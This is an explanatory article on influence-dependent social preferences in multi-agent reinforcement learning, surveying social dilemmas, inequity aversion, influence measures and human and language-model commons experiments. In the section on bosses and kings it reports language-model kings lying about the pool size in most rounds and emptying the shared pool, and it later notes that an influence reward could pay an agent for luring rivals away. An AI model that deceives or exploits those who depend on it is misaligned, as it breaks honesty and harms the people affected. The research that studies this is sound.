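# Influence-dependent social preferences in multi-agent reinforcement learning

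## What is a social preference in a learning agent, and how can agents differ in influence?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at once. What happens next depends on all their actions, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Usually, each agent still learns only from its own reward.

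A social preference is a term in an agent's objective that depends on how the other agents are doing. A number called the social weight sets how much this term counts relative to the agent's own reward. Researchers have typically given every agent in a group the same weight. This makes sense when the agents are interchangeable, but less clearly so when one agent can help or harm the others far more than they can help or harm it. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes an agent-specific multiplier, the social drive modifier, which gives agents with more impact a heavier social term. Whether concern for others should grow with influence over them is still an open question, partly because "concern" and "influence" can each mean several things.

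### The dilemma

Social preferences matter most where private and common interests pull apart. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
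|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 4 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So whatever the other player does, defecting gains the defector one point and takes three from the other player. Both players therefore defect and end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

Not every social dilemma has exactly this reward structure. Leibo and colleagues require that mutual cooperation yield more reward than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other. They also require a reason to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one), fear (defecting is safer if the other agent defects), or both, as in the table above.

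The table leaves out time, and overfishing a lake takes many decisions. Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperativeness belongs to a whole policy rather than a single action, and defined the sequential social dilemma accordingly. It is a game played over many steps, with one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting. When the long-run returns of those policies are entered in the table, they satisfy the same inequalities. Because cooperativeness comes in degrees, researchers have to choose where to draw the line between the two sets. In an apple-gathering game, Leibo and colleagues drew it using the rate at which an agent fired a beam that knocks its rival out of play, and found that agents learned to fire more often where apples were scarce.

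### Coins, Harvest and Cleanup

Much of the research uses three small grid games. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced one of them, Coins, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Two players, each assigned a colour, move around a board where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, so the pair loses a point overall. If both players take coins of either colour at the same rate, each averages zero, because half the coins the other player takes lose it 2 points each. Agents trained selfishly came close to this, averaging about 2 points a game. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards learned to take only their own coins and averaged 68.

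In Harvest, a group collects apples worth one point each, and an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, had five agents play for 1,000 steps. The chance of regrowth at each step was 5 per cent with three or more apples nearby, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a recent benchmark suite, uses lower nonzero rates of 2.5, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. With either set of rates, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains one point, but no more apples grow there for the rest of the game, so agents cooperate by leaving apples where few remain.

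Harvest agents can also fire a beam at one another. In the version described in Hughes and colleagues' appendix, a hit lowers the shooter's score by 1 and the target's by 50. In Demir and colleagues' ten-agent version, a hit instead removes the target from play for 25 steps. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable, because the beam is the most direct way for one agent to change another's score.

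In Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced alongside their Harvest experiments, agents must work to keep apples growing, whereas in Harvest they must limit how much they pick. Apples are again worth 1 and grow in a field, but their growth depends on a river that fills with waste. New waste appears with probability one half at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the river. As waste builds up, apple growth slows and eventually stops. An agent has to leave the field to clear waste and earns no reward for clearing it. The river is already saturated when the game begins, so no apples grow unless an agent cleans it. When Guo and colleagues trained each agent on its own reward, the group's return was zero. The fining beam works as it does in Harvest.

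### The social preferences

The simplest remedy is to give an agent a share in the other's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, defined a prosocial agent's utility as

Uᵢ = (1 − α) · rᵢ + α · rⱼ

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and rⱼ its partner's. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it weighs both rewards equally, and at 1 it ignores its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player with α = 0.5 gets a utility of 3 from mutual cooperation, 2 when exactly one player defects and 1 from mutual defection. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other does. Social psychologists distinguish the "given matrix", which the rules of the game lay down, from the "effective matrix", on which a player with social preferences actually acts.

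Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea in Stag Hunts, where hunting together earns the highest reward and hunting alone earns the lowest. They proved that in the two-player version, making even one agent prosocial enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. They also warned that an agent with α close to 1 may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair, so their experiments used only α = 0 and α = 0.5.

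The other two preferences compare agents with each other, and for that a single step's reward is a poor guide, since one agent may eat now and the other a moment later. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a smoothed reward, a running sum in which old rewards fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the learning algorithm's discount factor and λ is a decay parameter. Demir and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.9, so an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts for about 0.32 of its original reward.

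Suppose agents A and B have smoothed rewards of 2.5 and 1.25, and γλ is 0.8. A then eats an apple, which gives a reward of 1, and B does not. A's smoothed reward becomes 0.8 × 2.5 + 1 = 3, and B's becomes 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Under the additive preference with α = 0.5, which uses only current-step rewards, both agents receive 0.5. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a variant that keeps the agent's own reward whole and adds a fraction of the others' average smoothed reward. With a fraction of 0.1, A would receive 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 and B would receive 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

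Inequity aversion penalises differences. Hughes and colleagues took it from a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt and adapted it to games played over time:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the others. The weight α (unrelated to the α of the additive preference) applies when the agent is behind, and β applies when it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare these two penalties to envy and guilt, respectively. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which penalize being behind 100 times as much as being ahead by the same amount. For the pair above, A is ahead by 2, so it loses 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 and ends the step with 0.9. B is behind by 2, so it loses 5 × 2 = 10 and ends the step with −10.

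Social value orientation, which McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, brought over from social psychology, sets a target ratio between the others' reward and one's own and expresses it as an angle:

θᵢ = arctan(average of the others' e / eᵢ), and uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θᵢ|

A target θ* of 0° describes an individualist, 45° an agent that aims at equal shares, and 90° an altruist. The weight w sets how strongly an agent is penalized for missing its target. A's current angle is arctan(1/3), about 18°, and B's is arctan(3), about 72°, so both are about 27°, or 0.46 radians, from a 45° target. With w = 0.2, the value McKee and colleagues chose for their variant of Harvest, the penalty is about 0.09 for each agent, which leaves A with a reward of 0.91 for the step and B with −0.09. The angles depend only on the ratio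 of the smoothed rewards, so rewards of 30 and 10 would give the same angles.

Mohamed and colleagues use the same name for a different formula, a weighted sum of the agent's own smoothed reward and the others' average, with the angle setting the weights. Under this formula, B always gains when A does better, as long as the angle is strictly between 0° and 180°. Under McKee and colleagues' formula with a 45° target, B can reduce its penalty either by earning more or by making A earn less, and inequity aversion gives B the same two options. Hughes and colleagues found the second option useful in Harvest, where a single agent averse to being behind, in a group of five, could restrain overharvesters by fining them, though the fines took away a lot of reward. In Cleanup, aversion to being behind did not improve cooperation, but aversion to being ahead did. In groups of five agents averse to being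 ahead, two regularly went off to clean. A large share of the group needed this aversion, however, because agents without it could exploit those who had it.

All of these terms, as usually implemented, need the other agents' actual rewards, which Mohamed and colleagues point out are rarely available outside a simulation. They also leave open how large the weight should be, and a larger weight is not always better. Guo and colleagues varied how much a co-player's reward counted relative to an agent's own. In Cleanup, the group's return was zero with no sharing, peaked at about 1,780 when the other's reward counted half, and fell to 970 with full sharing. They suggest that an agent whose reward depends on everybody has trouble working out which of its actions helped. In the open version of Harvest, however, full sharing worked best.

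Agents also need not all have the same preference. McKee and colleagues drew each agent's target angle at random around a common mean. In Cleanup, mixed groups with a mean of 75° earned about 1,940, compared with 564 for groups of altruists all at 90°. In their Harvest variant, the uniform altruists did better. The uniform groups had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, so some of the gain in Cleanup may come from the lower mean angle rather than the variety. The agents had identical abilities, and their angles were unrelated to how each could affect the others.

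### Payoff advantage and influence

Inequity aversion and social value orientation treat a gap in rewards as a problem whatever its cause. Suppose A earns 1.5 for every apple and B earns 0.5, like the high-reward and low-reward agents of Demir and colleagues. If both harvest at the same careful pace, their smoothed rewards will be 3 to 1, as in the worked example, and B will take the same penalty of 10 although A has done nothing wrong. Hughes and colleagues noted in 2018 that the mix of preferences in a group needs particular care in games with asymmetric outcomes.

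Demir and colleagues call a dilemma asymmetric if the agents differ in any of the four basic payoffs (for mutual cooperation, exploiting, being exploited, and mutual defection) while each still faces a dilemma. This definition is too broad for studying influence because it covers both agents that earn more from the same behaviour and agents whose behaviour affects others more.

Several farmers draw water from one channel. The first has better soil and gets twice the crop from the same water and work. This is a payoff advantage, and it doesn't affect the neighbours. The second has the plot at the top of the channel and controls the sluice gate. If the gate stays shut, everyone downstream loses half a harvest, however hard they work. This farmer has influence on returns, because the farmer's actions change what others later receive. When the third farmer sows, the rest sow too, although any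 other week would have done just as well. This farmer has influence on behaviour, but it leaves nobody better or worse off. One person could hold all three positions, but the farmer who controls the gate may also have the poorest soil.

The Prisoner's Dilemma can show the same separation numerically. Social psychologists working with interdependence theory, an account of how people's outcomes depend on one another, use a measure called fate control, which is how much one player's choice changes the other's average outcome. The study *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* applies it to two-by-two games. If the row player cooperates, the column player averages 3.5; if the row player defects, the column player averages 0.5. Fate control is therefore 3, and it is the same in both directions. Adding two points to the row player's payoff in every cell makes the dilemma asymmetric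 but leaves fate control at 3 each way. If, in the original game, the row player's defection took five points from the column player instead of three, the row player's fate control would rise to 5 and the column player's would stay at 3, though both would still gain exactly one point by defecting.

The theory measures influence on behaviour separately, as behaviour control, which is one player's ability to induce the other to vary their choice by varying its own. In the original table, behaviour control is zero because the column player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the row player does. The row player can therefore change the column player's score by three points, but within a single round this gives the column player no reason to act differently.

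The distinctions can be harder to draw in the learning games. Demir and colleagues' wide-zap agents, whose beam covers a larger area, earn the same per apple as everyone else and differ only in what they can do to others. Their reward-asymmetric version of Coins is harder to classify. When the low-reward agent takes a coin of the high-reward agent's colour, the victim loses 3 points; in the reverse case the victim loses 1. The agent with the payoff advantage therefore has the smaller influence on returns if influence is measured in points. But a coin is worth 1.5 points to the high-reward agent and 0.5 to the low-reward agent, so each victim loses the value of two of its own coins, and the two agents are equally powerful by that measure. Any rule that ties concern to influence therefore needs a specified unit. Attempts to measure influence between learning agents predate this debate. For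 example, *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) uses the Value of Interaction, which combines an agent's effect on another's rewards with its effect on the situations the other ends up in.

### Whose influence sets the weight?

A social preference can depend on influence in two ways. First, an agent may care more about others when it has more influence on the rest of the group. Each agent then has one weight, which rises with that influence. The social drive modifier is a weight of this type. Second, an agent may care more about those who affect it. The weight is then specific to a pair of agents, so agent i gives extra consideration to agent j because j has a large effect on i's returns.

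Earlier work explored versions of both ideas. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play the Stag Hunt on a star-shaped network, where one central agent plays with all the others, and found that making only the central agent prosocial could greatly improve the outcome. On a fully connected network, even making many agents prosocial sometimes failed to help. Their result concerns where a given amount of concern for others helps most, not whether the central agent needs a larger amount. The second idea is closer to reciprocity, the principle behind tit-for-tat. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) applies this principle to learning agents by rewarding them for reciprocating the influence that others have on their returns.

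The two rules give the same weights when influence is mutual and equal, but opposite ones when it is lopsided. On the farmers' channel, under the first rule, whoever controls the gate gives heavy weight to the downstream farmers' rewards. Under the second, the downstream farmers, who already depend on the gatekeeper, give heavy weight to the gatekeeper's reward, while the gatekeeper gives almost none to theirs.

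## Do influential agents restrain themselves without being made to?

Giving influential agents a heavier social weight is of little use if they already hold back. The farmer at the sluice gate may keep it open out of goodwill or because the downstream farmers help repair the channel, or may take the water. Researchers have put language models and people in similar positions without adjusting their preferences. Some looked after the shared resource for the whole game, and others emptied it in the first round.

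### Bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four language-model agents draw on a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round an agent can take up to $30, in steps of $3, and its payoff is

πᵢ = zᵢ/3 + (what all four leave in the pool)/4

where zᵢ is the amount it takes. Taking $3 therefore gains an agent 25 cents in that round and costs each of the others 75 cents. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a ceiling of $120, so the group can take $60 a round, or $15 each, indefinitely. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses.

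In the symmetric game, all four agents choose at once. In the boss game, one agent moves last, after seeing what the three "workers" took, but has the same $30 limit as they do. In the third game, a king also moves last and can take everything the three "peasants" leave. In the fourth, the king first tells the peasants how large the pool is, and may lie.

The king has a lot of influence on returns. If the peasants take $12 each, $84 remains. If the king takes all of it instead of nothing, he gains $7 and each peasant loses $21. A peasant who takes the full $30 costs each of the others $7.50.

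Borah tested eleven models, running each game five times per model with the same model in all four roles. Several of the models were already old by May 2026, including GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), o3 and o4-mini (both April 2025). In the symmetric game, ten of the eleven kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run, and o4-mini did so in two runs of five. The share of runs that lasted fell by an average of 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could lie. The table gives the average share of the remaining pool that the dominant agent took each round.

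| Model | Boss | King | King who could lie | Runs lasting 12 rounds under a king who could not lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 30% | 48% | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 35% | 15% | 52% | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 26% | 30% | 3 of 5 |
| o3 | 18% | 42% | 21% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 38% | 59% | 0 of 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 40% | 87% | 0 of 5 |
| Grok-4.1 (fast, non-reasoning) | 42% | 48% | 100% | 0 of 5 |
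| o4-mini | 36% | 90% | 80% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 96% | 96% | 0 of 5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 5 |

Five runs per model is a small sample, and it provides less evidence than it seems to because Borah used a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic. Some models' results don't vary across the five runs.

Payoffs also became less equal. On Borah's scale, 1 means that all four agents earn the same and 0.25 means that one agent earns everything. Every model scored at least 0.978 in the symmetric game. The score fell by an average of 4.3 per cent with a boss, 14.6 per cent with a king and 28.6 per cent with a king who could lie. Grok-4.1 scored the minimum of 0.25 in the last of these games because its peasants took nothing and its king took the whole $120 in the first round. But a high score can mean that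 everyone is equally poor. GPT-5's groups still scored 0.952 with a king, although their total payoff had dropped from about $925 to $185.

In some of the groups that lasted, the dominant agent held back. Gemini-3.1-Flash's peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in every round, and its king compensated by staying within that share in all but one of the twelve rounds. GPT-5's boss, by contrast, took the maximum of about $30 in every round, and the pool lasted because the workers took only about $9 each. When GPT-5 played a king with no limit, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average.

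When the king could lie, it announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models for which Borah analysed the announcements. The false figure was usually too low. Lying didn't detectably shorten the life of the pool compared with the ordinary king game, but it gave the king a larger share of the payoff.

### Would a selfish king hold back too?

A king who leaves money in the pool may be acting out of self-interest rather than concern for the peasants. Suppose the peasants keep taking $12 each. A king who takes $24 a round earns $23 and leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. After eleven such rounds, the king can take all $84 in the twelfth and earn another $28, for a total of $281. A king who takes everything in the first round earns only $28. So a selfish king who plans ahead will hold back until the last round.

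GPT-4o's king behaved much like this. It took roughly $15 to $20 a round through the eleventh round and about $75 in the twelfth, reasoning that "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" because it was the final month. The peasants' written reasoning changed in the same way. The final round is the only one in which leaving money in the pool has to come from concern for the others, and GPT-4o showed little of that concern in it.

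The early collapses are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-4o-mini's king earned about $25 by nearly emptying the pool in the first round, which is poor play even for a purely selfish agent. Borah also asked six of the models, including GPT-4o-mini, separate questions about whether to take the maximum at once or harvest sustainably for a higher total. All six answered at least 92 per cent correctly, so they could recognise the better plan, but most did not follow it as king.

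The models' explanations don't settle the question either. Two annotators labelled samples of the written reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. They judged 80 per cent of GPT-5's samples prosocial when it played the boss, 25 per cent when it played the king, and none when the king could lie. But each figure comes from about ten samples, and Llama-3.3-70B, playing the king, sometimes wrote about balancing extraction with conservation while taking $60.

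### A sudden switch as the gap grows

The king's position differs from the peasants' in kind. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, instead varied the size of a difference between two agents, both running on Google's Gemini Pro. In one of their games, a version of the economists' Cournot model of competing firms, each agent chooses a quantity xᵢ to produce and earns

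πᵢ = xᵢ · (bᵢ − total quantity)

where bᵢ is the agent's valuation, or how much each unit is worth to it before the price effect. When both valuations are 15, two selfish agents settle on 5 units each and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75, they earn about 28. The language-model agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round.

Yao and colleagues then gave the agents different valuations. When the gap was small, the agents kept producing similar amounts, and one of them passed up the quantity that would have earned it the most that round. When the gap was large, both played their selfish best replies, and the shift between the two behaviors was abrupt.

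To describe this, they fitted an objective with a social weight on the other agent's estimated payoff and a penalty for producing a different quantity from that agent. The penalty drops to zero once matching the other agent would lower an agent's own payoff by more than a fixed tolerance. In this game, matching an opponent who produces x lowers the payoff of an agent with valuation b by ((b − 3x)/2)². Against an opponent producing 3.75, this restraint reduces the payoff by 3.5 points a round for an agent with a valuation of 15 and by 23.8 for one with a valuation of 21.

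The finding is suggestive at best. Yao and colleagues don't report the gap at which the switch happens or the number of runs, and they derived the tolerance rule from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Some of the cooperation came from their instructions, because in the prompt they print for cooperative play, they explain how both sides gain by holding back and advise the agent to punish an opponent who doesn't. A higher valuation is also a payoff advantage. Whatever the valuations, an extra unit from either agent lowers the other's earnings by the quantity the other produces, so the agent with the higher valuation does more harm only because it has an incentive to produce more.

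### People as kings

Borah took the roles and payoffs from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment with university students. Groups of four played a single round, so nobody had a future harvest to protect. Nine groups played the symmetric commons game, eight played with a boss and nineteen with a king.

Peasants left an average of $13.41 of the $30 that each could have taken, so kings found about $70 in the pool and took about $48 of it. The group's earnings come to about $55, compared with a maximum of $120 if nobody had taken anything and a minimum of $40. Groups with a boss left about as much in the pool as groups of equals (p = 0.71), but there were so few groups that a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

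Borah says human kings took $18.16 and concludes that GPT-4o, whose king took $17.40 in the first round, comes closest to people. This misreads the original figure. Cox and colleagues report the king's decision as $30 minus the amount taken, so human kings took $18.16 more than the $30 limit on everyone else. GPT-4o's king took much less than human kings in its first round, but more than they did in its last round, which is the fairer comparison with a one-round game.

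Cox and colleagues also ran a version in which the money starts out in private hands. Each player receives $10 and can contribute to a group fund that triples the contribution, and the king can then take from the fund. The possible payoffs are the same as in the commons game, and peasants gave up about as much. But kings took only $0.63, compared with $18.16 on the same scale in the commons game, even though they had the same influence on returns in both. Inequity aversion cannot explain this difference, because it depends only on payoffs. Cox and colleagues explain it by reciprocity. A peasant who contributes private money makes the king better off than at the start, whereas every dollar that a peasant takes from a common pool makes the king worse off.

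### When the weaker player has leverage

A one-round game gives the peasants no way to respond to a greedy king. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied repeated games, in which they can. Each of n players receives an endowment eᵢ every round and contributes a fraction xᵢ of it to a common fund. The fund multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity rᵢ and pays out equal shares:

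uᵢ = (1/n) · Σⱼ rⱼeⱼxⱼ + (1 − xᵢ) · eᵢ

A player who contributes everything gives each of the others rᵢeᵢ/n and loses (1 − rᵢ/n) · eᵢ. Influence on returns is thus the product of productivity and endowment, divided by the size of the group. If another round follows with probability δ, Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be stable only if every player with an endowment satisfies

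(δ/n) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼeⱼ ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n) · eᵢ

The left side is what the player would lose next round if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what the player gains now by contributing nothing. A selfish player therefore cooperates because of the others' influence on it, not because of its own influence on them. If one player holds nearly all the endowment, the others have too little influence on that player, and full cooperation is impossible.

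Hauser and colleagues tested the idea on 436 people recruited online, pairing them for at least 20 rounds. The table applies the formulas above to the values they used, with player 1's figure first.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Gives the other player | Costs the contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 40, 40 | 10, 10 |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 60, 20 | 15, 5 |
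| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 47.5, 32.5 | 2.5, 17.5 |
| Aligned | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 71.25, 16.25 | 3.75, 8.75 |
| Misaligned | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 23.75, 48.75 | 1.25, 26.25 |

In the aligned treatment, where the more productive player also had the larger endowment, pairs generated the highest surplus of the five treatments. Most richer players contributed the same fraction of their endowment as their partners, which meant three times as many tokens. In the misaligned treatment, cooperation broke down. The richer player often matched only the number of tokens the poorer player gave. In 12.4 per cent of rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 tokens and the richer one gave 25 of 75.

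Cooperation did best in the aligned treatment, even though influence was most unequal there, at 71.25 to 16.25. The difference lies in how much the richer player gave up by cooperating. An aligned rich player gave up 3.75 tokens by contributing everything and stood to lose 16.25 if the partner stopped. A misaligned rich player gave up 26.25 and stood to lose only 23.75, so contributing everything was a net loss even if the game was certain to continue.

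Unequal endowments alone also reduced cooperation, and the richer player contributed a smaller share than the poorer one. But equal endowments are not always best for cooperation. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the theory predicts the most cooperation when the more productive player receives about 69% of the total endowment.

### Upstream and downstream

In irrigation, the weaker side has another kind of leverage. The upstream farmer reaches the water first, but the channel depends on everyone's work. *Evolution of cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas* (Janssen and Rollins, 2012) sets out to explain irrigation games in which downstream players invest less in the shared infrastructure if they don't receive a large enough share of the water. An upstream player who takes too much will therefore soon have less water available.

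The behaviour of real participants fits this. In *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas*, Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues ran such games with villagers in rural Colombia and Thailand, and they point to many complex irrigation systems that run without a central authority. In a two-player version, Pérez, Baggio and colleagues (2012) found that the player with first access to the resource invested more than the downstream player. According to Janssen and Rollins, the groups in field experiments that produced the most also shared more equally. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way. Fair sharing may keep the downstream players investing, or a good harvest may make sharing easier.

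Janssen and Rollins then built a simulation to study how such habits could arise. In it, cooperative behaviour spreads through competition between groups. They reproduced the field pattern when the agents also regularly took part in easier dilemmas among equals. In this model, restraint by the advantaged can grow out of cooperation learned elsewhere. The result shows that such a history is possible, but the simulation involved no human players.

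### Unequal payoffs

*Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007) reports an experiment on payoff advantage in which pairs of students played 40 rounds. In one symmetric game both players earned 12 for mutual cooperation, and in another both earned 8, with the other payoffs in proportion. In the asymmetric game, one player had the high payoffs and the other had the low ones. Players cooperated 59 per cent of the time in the high-payoff game, 70 per cent in the low-payoff game and 39 per cent in the asymmetric game. Only one of the nine asymmetric pairs sustained mutual cooperation for more than 20 rounds, compared with eleven of the eighteen symmetric pairs.

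The drop was not due to the advantaged players, who cooperated slightly more often than their partners (40.6 versus 36.9 per cent). After mutual cooperation, the low-payoff player defected alone nine times and the high-payoff player twice. Most of the earlier studies that Beckenkamp and colleagues review found a difference in the same direction, though some found none.

High-payoff players in this game had less influence, at least in points. By the fate-control measure, the low-payoff player's choice changes the partner's average score by 12, while the high-payoff player's choice changes the partner's by 8. The experiment therefore shows that unequal rewards can damage cooperation when the more influential player earns less, but it provides little evidence about whether powerful players restrain themselves. It also suggests that disagreement over what each side owes can do harm even when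 neither side dominates. The players could have earned equal amounts if the low-payoff player had defected every fourth round and the high-payoff player had always cooperated, but no pair found that arrangement.

The order of moves also matters. In *Asymmetric Payoffs in Simultaneous and Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, unequal payoffs again reduced cooperation when players chose at the same time. When they took turns, cooperation was highest if the disadvantaged player moved first and the advantaged player second. Kings also moved last, but they reduced cooperation. However, a king can take everything the others have left, while the second player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has the same two choices as the first.

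Together, the human studies contradict the idea that power by itself makes people greedy. Those with the advantage contributed generously when it cost them little or when they needed the other side's cooperation. They took much more when they faced a common pool with no later rounds. Restraint was unreliable when it was expensive and the other side had little leverage, as in the misaligned treatment. An added social preference would make the most difference under those conditions.

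### From prompted models to trained agents

The language-model kings may not show what a powerful reinforcement learning agent would do, because Borah's prompts describe the rules and the payoff formula and ask how much to take, without stating a goal. Nobody knows what social weight, if any, a language model prompted this way puts on the others' payoffs. The weights that Yao and colleagues inferred rose as trust grew and fell to zero in the last round, whereas a social term in a trained agent's reward still applies in the last round. In the final round of Borah's game, a king that had learned the game well would take nothing if its objective counted each peasant's payoff at more than a ninth of its own.

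The language models also had no chance to learn across games. GPT-4o-mini's king could empty the pool in the first round of every run and never adjust. A reinforcement learning agent that did this would collect a low return, and over many games it could learn that waiting brings a higher one. But training may also teach an agent to exploit the others more skilfully, and selfish learners can fail outright, as they did in Cleanup. The prompted models may therefore show more or less restraint than trained agents would. Demir and colleagues' baselines, trained without a social preference in asymmetric Coins and Harvest, are a closer comparison.

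## How can an agent's influence on others be measured?

Some measures of influence count only the influence an agent exercises, while others count what the agent could do. A gatekeeper who opens the sluice every week does the downstream farmers no harm, but could halve their harvest at any time. This gatekeeper scores zero on the first kind of measure and high on the second, so a social weight tied to influence would be negligible or heavy depending on the measure.

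Suppose the gatekeeper opens or shuts the gate each week, and one neighbour sees the choice before either working in the field or mending the channel. When the gate is open, the neighbour works in the field 90 per cent of the time and harvests 10 sacks on average. When it is shut, the neighbour works there 10 per cent of the time and harvests 5 sacks on average.

### Influence on behaviour

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid agents for changing what others do. Agent k's reward is α times its ordinary reward from the game plus β times an influence reward:

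cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p̄(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the other agents. The first term inside the brackets is the probability of each of j's actions, given what k did. The second, p̄, is the same probability averaged over everything k might have done instead, weighted by how likely k was to choose each alternative. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

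If the gatekeeper opens the gate half the time, the neighbour works in the field 50 per cent of the time on average. Opening the gate raises this to 90 per cent, so its influence is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Shutting the gate lowers it to 10 per cent and also has an influence of about 0.53 bits.

The influence reward, averaged over k's actions, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much an observer learns about one action from seeing the other. If the neighbour always responded one way to an open gate and the opposite way to a shut one, the mutual information would be 1 bit. Jaques and colleagues used the score for each action instead of the average because they expected this to help agents learn which of their actions had an effect.

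Three experiments tested the reward with groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. In the first, some agents moved first and earned the influence reward, while the others could see their actions. In the second, agents sent one another messages and earned the reward when a message changed what a listener did. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to work out its influence. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

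| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat the selfish agents, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The influence scores come from the best settings found in a search, each run with five random seeds. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues also excluded runs in which an agent failed to learn to collect apples, because having one fewer harvester makes it easier for the others to do well.

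One run of Cleanup shows how influence could help. An influencer learned to move only when going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. In a separate test, one agent could eat apples or first release another agent from a box. Selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of games.

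The formula doesn't include anyone's reward, so it doesn't distinguish help from harm, and shutting the gate scores as much as opening it. An influencer in Cleanup that walked towards an empty part of the field to lure its rivals away from the apples would score as well as the honest one, as long as they followed. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in a non-cooperative way, but argue that messages avoid the problem because a listener can ignore a message that doesn't help it. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were influenced more by messages did earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, so listeners would have learned to ignore a liar, and Jaques and colleagues note that this may not hold in one-off encounters. The argument also doesn't cover physical actions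 such as shutting a gate, which a farmer cannot ignore.

### Influence on returns

To tell help from harm, a measure has to include the other agent's reward. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, defined the niceness of an action as

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the affected agent's expected return when the acting agent is in state s, before the acting agent chooses an action. Q(s, a) is the affected agent's expected return once the acting agent has chosen action a. If the gatekeeper opens the gate half the time, the neighbour expects 7.5 sacks, so opening the gate has a niceness of +2.5 and shutting it has a niceness of −2.5.

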